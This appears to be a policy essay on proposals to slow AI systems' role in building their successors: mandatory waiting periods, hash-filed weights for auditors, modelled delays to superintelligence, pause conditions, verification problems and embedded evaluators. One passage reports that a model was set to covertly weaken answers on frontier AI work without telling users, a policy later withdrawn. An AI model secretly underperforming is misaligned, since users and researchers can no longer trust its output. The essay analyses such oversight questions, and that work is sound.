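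A wait doesn't by itself keep people involved, though. An automated laboratory could train a model, wait 60 days and then set the model to work on its successor without anyone having examined it. This would be slower but still full recursive self-improvement. To prevent it, someone has to examine the model during the wait and have the power to forbid its use. Amodei's wider proposal allows for this, since the agency could extend the wait and the government could block a model's internal use. Anthropic's own trial has no such outside authority.

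### Closing the loopholes

A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests preventing this by comparing each version with the last model that completed its wait, not with the version before it. Ten improvements of 2% would then count as one of about 22%, and the company would have to wait.

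She also describes how an auditor could check the dates. The developer would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, and file it with the auditor. For a set period after that, which might start at 10 days and rise to 90, the developer could use that version only for safety testing. Changing a single weight produces a different hash, so the developer couldn't later pass off another model as the one it filed. The auditor wouldn't need a copy of the weights, which reduces the risk of theft. In an emergency, such as an attack by a harmful model that only the new one could counter, the auditor could let the developer use one named version early for that purpose.

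A hash proves that a model existed on a certain date, but auditors would also need to see what was running on the company's computers to find a second model that the company never filed.

Deciding which research to forbid during the wait is harder. Work on reward cheating, for instance, may make a model both safer and better at long tasks. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* addresses a similar problem by proposing that companies be required to devote a minimum share of their compute to safety and, with limited exceptions, to publish all the code and results from that share. Auditors then wouldn't have to judge whether each project was about safety, because a company that used the compute to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its rivals. This could work well for ordinary safety research, but less well for work on hacking or weapons, where publication could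 be dangerous.

### How much time the measures buy

Lifland welcomes the waiting period but wants a longer one. The AI Futures Project has modelled the waiting period's effects, and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

| Measure | What it would delay | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
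| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |

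A 14-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 14 days because it applies to every new frontier model. But the delays don't fully add up, because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström instead assumes that research stops during each wait and that six generations remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days. The model suggests the real delay would be less than half of that.

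All of these estimates come from one group's model, and their ranges are wide. Lifland also assumed that the 60- to 90-day wait would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement, which he calls generous. Even so, a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. Gould and Bostock note that this is well short of the year or two Amodei hoped to gain. To gain that much, the wait under his speed limit would have to be much longer, or his other principles would have to provide most of the delay.

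Anthropic has also voluntarily delayed its next model, moving the start of pretraining from November to January at the earliest. It says it will wait longer if safety and security aren't good enough by then. Amodei says the company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026), the delay has helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

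By comparing simulated AI progress with and without this delay, the AI Futures Project estimates that it pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The estimate depends on the assumption that staff and existing models keep finding better methods during the delay, which the training run can use when it starts.

Delaying a model by six weeks can set a company's research back by much less than six weeks. If the delayed model would have made research 6% faster than the current one does, going without it for 42 days loses the company about two and a half days of research. If it would have made research 30% faster, the loss is nearly ten days. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of 9% per index point implies roughly that larger speedup for a model three points better. Lifland thinks the group's figure is slightly too low. It would be much too low if a particular danger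 depended on the delayed model's training run, because the whole six weeks would then count.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That is compatible with Lifland's estimate, because Anthropic could lose much of its lead over OpenAI while the world gained almost no time. The main benefit of the delay may be the work Anthropic does during it. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. Moving that many people could also slow the next model more than the late start does.

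The cost to Anthropic may also be small. Its shares rose about 7% when the market opened that day. Investors may just have been relieved that nothing had gone wrong, but they didn't punish the company for slowing down.

### When a pause would start and end

The proposals differ in what would trigger a stop and what would allow work to resume.

| Position | What would start a stop | What would end it |
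|---|---|---|
| Amodei | A model passes a capability threshold and safety hasn't kept up | Safety and security catch up |
| OpenAI | Going ahead would be an unacceptable safety risk | The safeguards are good enough |
| AI Futures Project | The danger is already sufficient | High confidence in how to build such AI safely, or failed talks with China |
| Häggström | The danger is already sufficient | No set condition; companies may have to abandon the project |

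Amodei's version stops one model at a time and interferes least with useful work. But it requires someone to judge whether a model is safe enough, and METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's current methods would detect a higher risk. A company could pass its own tests and resume work with the fault still there. Lifland opposes relying on such judgements for now and would rather cap the compute companies may use for AI research and development. An auditor can count chips more reliably than anyone can judge an argument about a model's aims.

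A fixed cap on compute would restrict AI development less and less as software became more efficient. Regulators would have to keep lowering it, and they would need good measurements of AI progress to know by how much.

If a pause covers only large training runs, researchers can keep testing ideas on small models and then apply what they learned to the first large run after the pause. Capability might then jump, leaving people less time to adjust than if it had risen steadily. To avoid this, a pause would also have to cover much of the research, which is harder to check.

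A pause with a fixed end date would be simple to agree on, but it might end before anyone had solved the safety problem. Requiring proof of safety first would avoid that, but the pause might never end, and companies losing money would press regulators to accept weaker evidence. A workable agreement would probably need both a review date and a safety test that the companies hadn't designed.

### Why a joint pause is hard to verify

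A company that honours a pause risks falling behind a rival that secretly continues. If AI is speeding up its own development, a head start of a few months could turn into a much larger advantage. Each company therefore has reason to cheat if it thinks others might, even if all would prefer a pause that everyone observed. Competition law can also restrict agreements between rivals to hold back their products, and Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

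Countries have solved a similar problem with missiles. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country inspected the other's bases and stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories. Together they destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles.

Inspectors could do this because a missile is a large object with one purpose. AI training uses chips, electricity and data that companies also need for ordinary business. Satellite images can reveal a giant data centre, but not whether its chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a new model. A developer could also divide the work between several sites, and small experiments run by agents would look like any other computing from outside.

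Cheating would also matter more under an AI agreement than under a nuclear one. One hidden training run might produce a model that then did the research for the next, whereas a few hidden missiles wouldn't have changed the balance between countries with thousands of nuclear weapons. Monitoring would therefore have to detect nearly every serious violation early.

The comparison offers some encouragement, because frontier training still needs a huge number of advanced chips, which only a few companies can afford. Inspectors who could read the computers' activity logs would learn far more than they could from satellite images. A government might accept such inspections of its own country's companies, but it would be much more reluctant to let in a rival power's inspectors, who could also learn how to build the models. The tools that the 1,300 employees asked for would have to prove what the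 chips were doing without revealing how to build the models.

### Competition with China

Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If China didn't slow down too, a 60-day wait that delayed superintelligence by 126 days would use up between a third and two-thirds of that lead. The United States could therefore adopt the speed limit by itself, but it would need a deal with China for the many years of slowdown that Lifland thinks alignment requires.

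Amodei would try to extend the lead with tighter controls on chip exports while also seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. He welcomes a hotline that the two governments have agreed to set up for reporting AI incidents. Mowshowitz agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions and supports the export bills that Amodei wants Congress to pass. However, China may see the controls as an attempt to keep it permanently behind, which could make it less willing to accept limits. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid this by having the United States pause first and turn to measures against China only if talks fail. That would be a more convincing offer, but the United States would lose part of its lead before it knew whether China would accept.

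The size of the lead also depends on security. If China could steal the weights of a new American model, it could catch up immediately, and slowing down would have gained nothing. Anthropic's work on protecting its weights is therefore useful even to people who want a much longer pause. Slower American progress would also slow Chinese developers if they learn partly by studying American models.

### Sharing the best model

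Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, doesn't want to slow recursive self-improvement and thinks companies should open it up as widely as possible. But he argues that anyone who does want to slow it should start with the company that has the best model. Under his proposal, that company would not use the model for frontier AI research, but everyone else would have access to it.

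He was responding to the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June. In its system card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safeguards, Anthropic said it had limited how well the model would help with frontier AI development, including pretraining systems and chip design (quoted in Willison, 2026). The model would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make the answers less effective without telling users, for example by altering the user's prompt or the model's internal activity. The company said it did this because recent models could speed up their own development, and it expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. After widespread anger from researchers, Anthropic walked the policy back.

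The secrecy was a serious flaw because a researcher who received bad code couldn't know whether Claude had made a mistake or Anthropic had weakened the answer. This problem might affect people training models to study alignment as well as competitors.

Howard's main objection would apply even to a visible limit. Anthropic could still use its best model to build the next one while making it harder for others to do the same. The frontier would keep moving and the leader would get further ahead, so the policy was a poor way to slow self-improvement.

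The frontier could still advance under Howard's rule, although he claims that it could not "by definition". Suppose company B uses company A's leading model to build a better one. B is now the leader and may not use its new model for research, but A may, and could use it to overtake B. Each advance would have to come from a company other than the current leader, which might slow progress and would spread power more evenly. The rule would also give everyone early access to the strongest models, including people who want them for hacking.

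Amodei's legal waiting period would partly answer Howard's objection, because it would bind the company that built the model. But it would only delay the leader's advantage. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and has set no end date. So it could use a new model for its own research after 14 days while the public still waited for access.

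### The rules that exist now

In September, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly the same access as employees. Amodei took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety rules, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, and METR's study of the company's progress is an early example of what outsiders can learn from internal records. Without evaluators, nobody outside a company could tell whether it was honouring a wait, though evaluators don't slow development themselves. For now they work at the company's invitation, which is why Amodei wants the law to require them.

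The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and AI companies signed on September 29, 2026, supports similar steps across the industry through voluntary commitments. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, not just AI that surpasses people, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

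| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Does it limit AI's role in building AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, under way at Anthropic | No, but they could check such a limit |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with deadlines in December and January | Not in the steps that have deadlines |
| Fable 5 limits | Walked back in June | Yes, but for customers and not for Anthropic |
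| Pretraining delay | Voluntary, until at least January | No, since AI-assisted research continues |
| 14-day wait | Voluntary experiment at Anthropic | Yes |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Proposal for a law | Yes |

Auditors under the Accord might still find that a company was letting AI build its successors unsupervised, but they could object only if the standards covered it. The standards due in January will therefore matter more than the auditors' arrival. They could, for example, require companies to record which model did which part of the research and to have a named person approve each new model before it starts building the next one.

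Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have complied with the law. Congress would still have to pass the speed limit, which would also need an agency with enough expertise to decide when 90 days was too short. Until then, Anthropic is free to shorten or abandon its 14-day wait, and its rivals don't have to wait.
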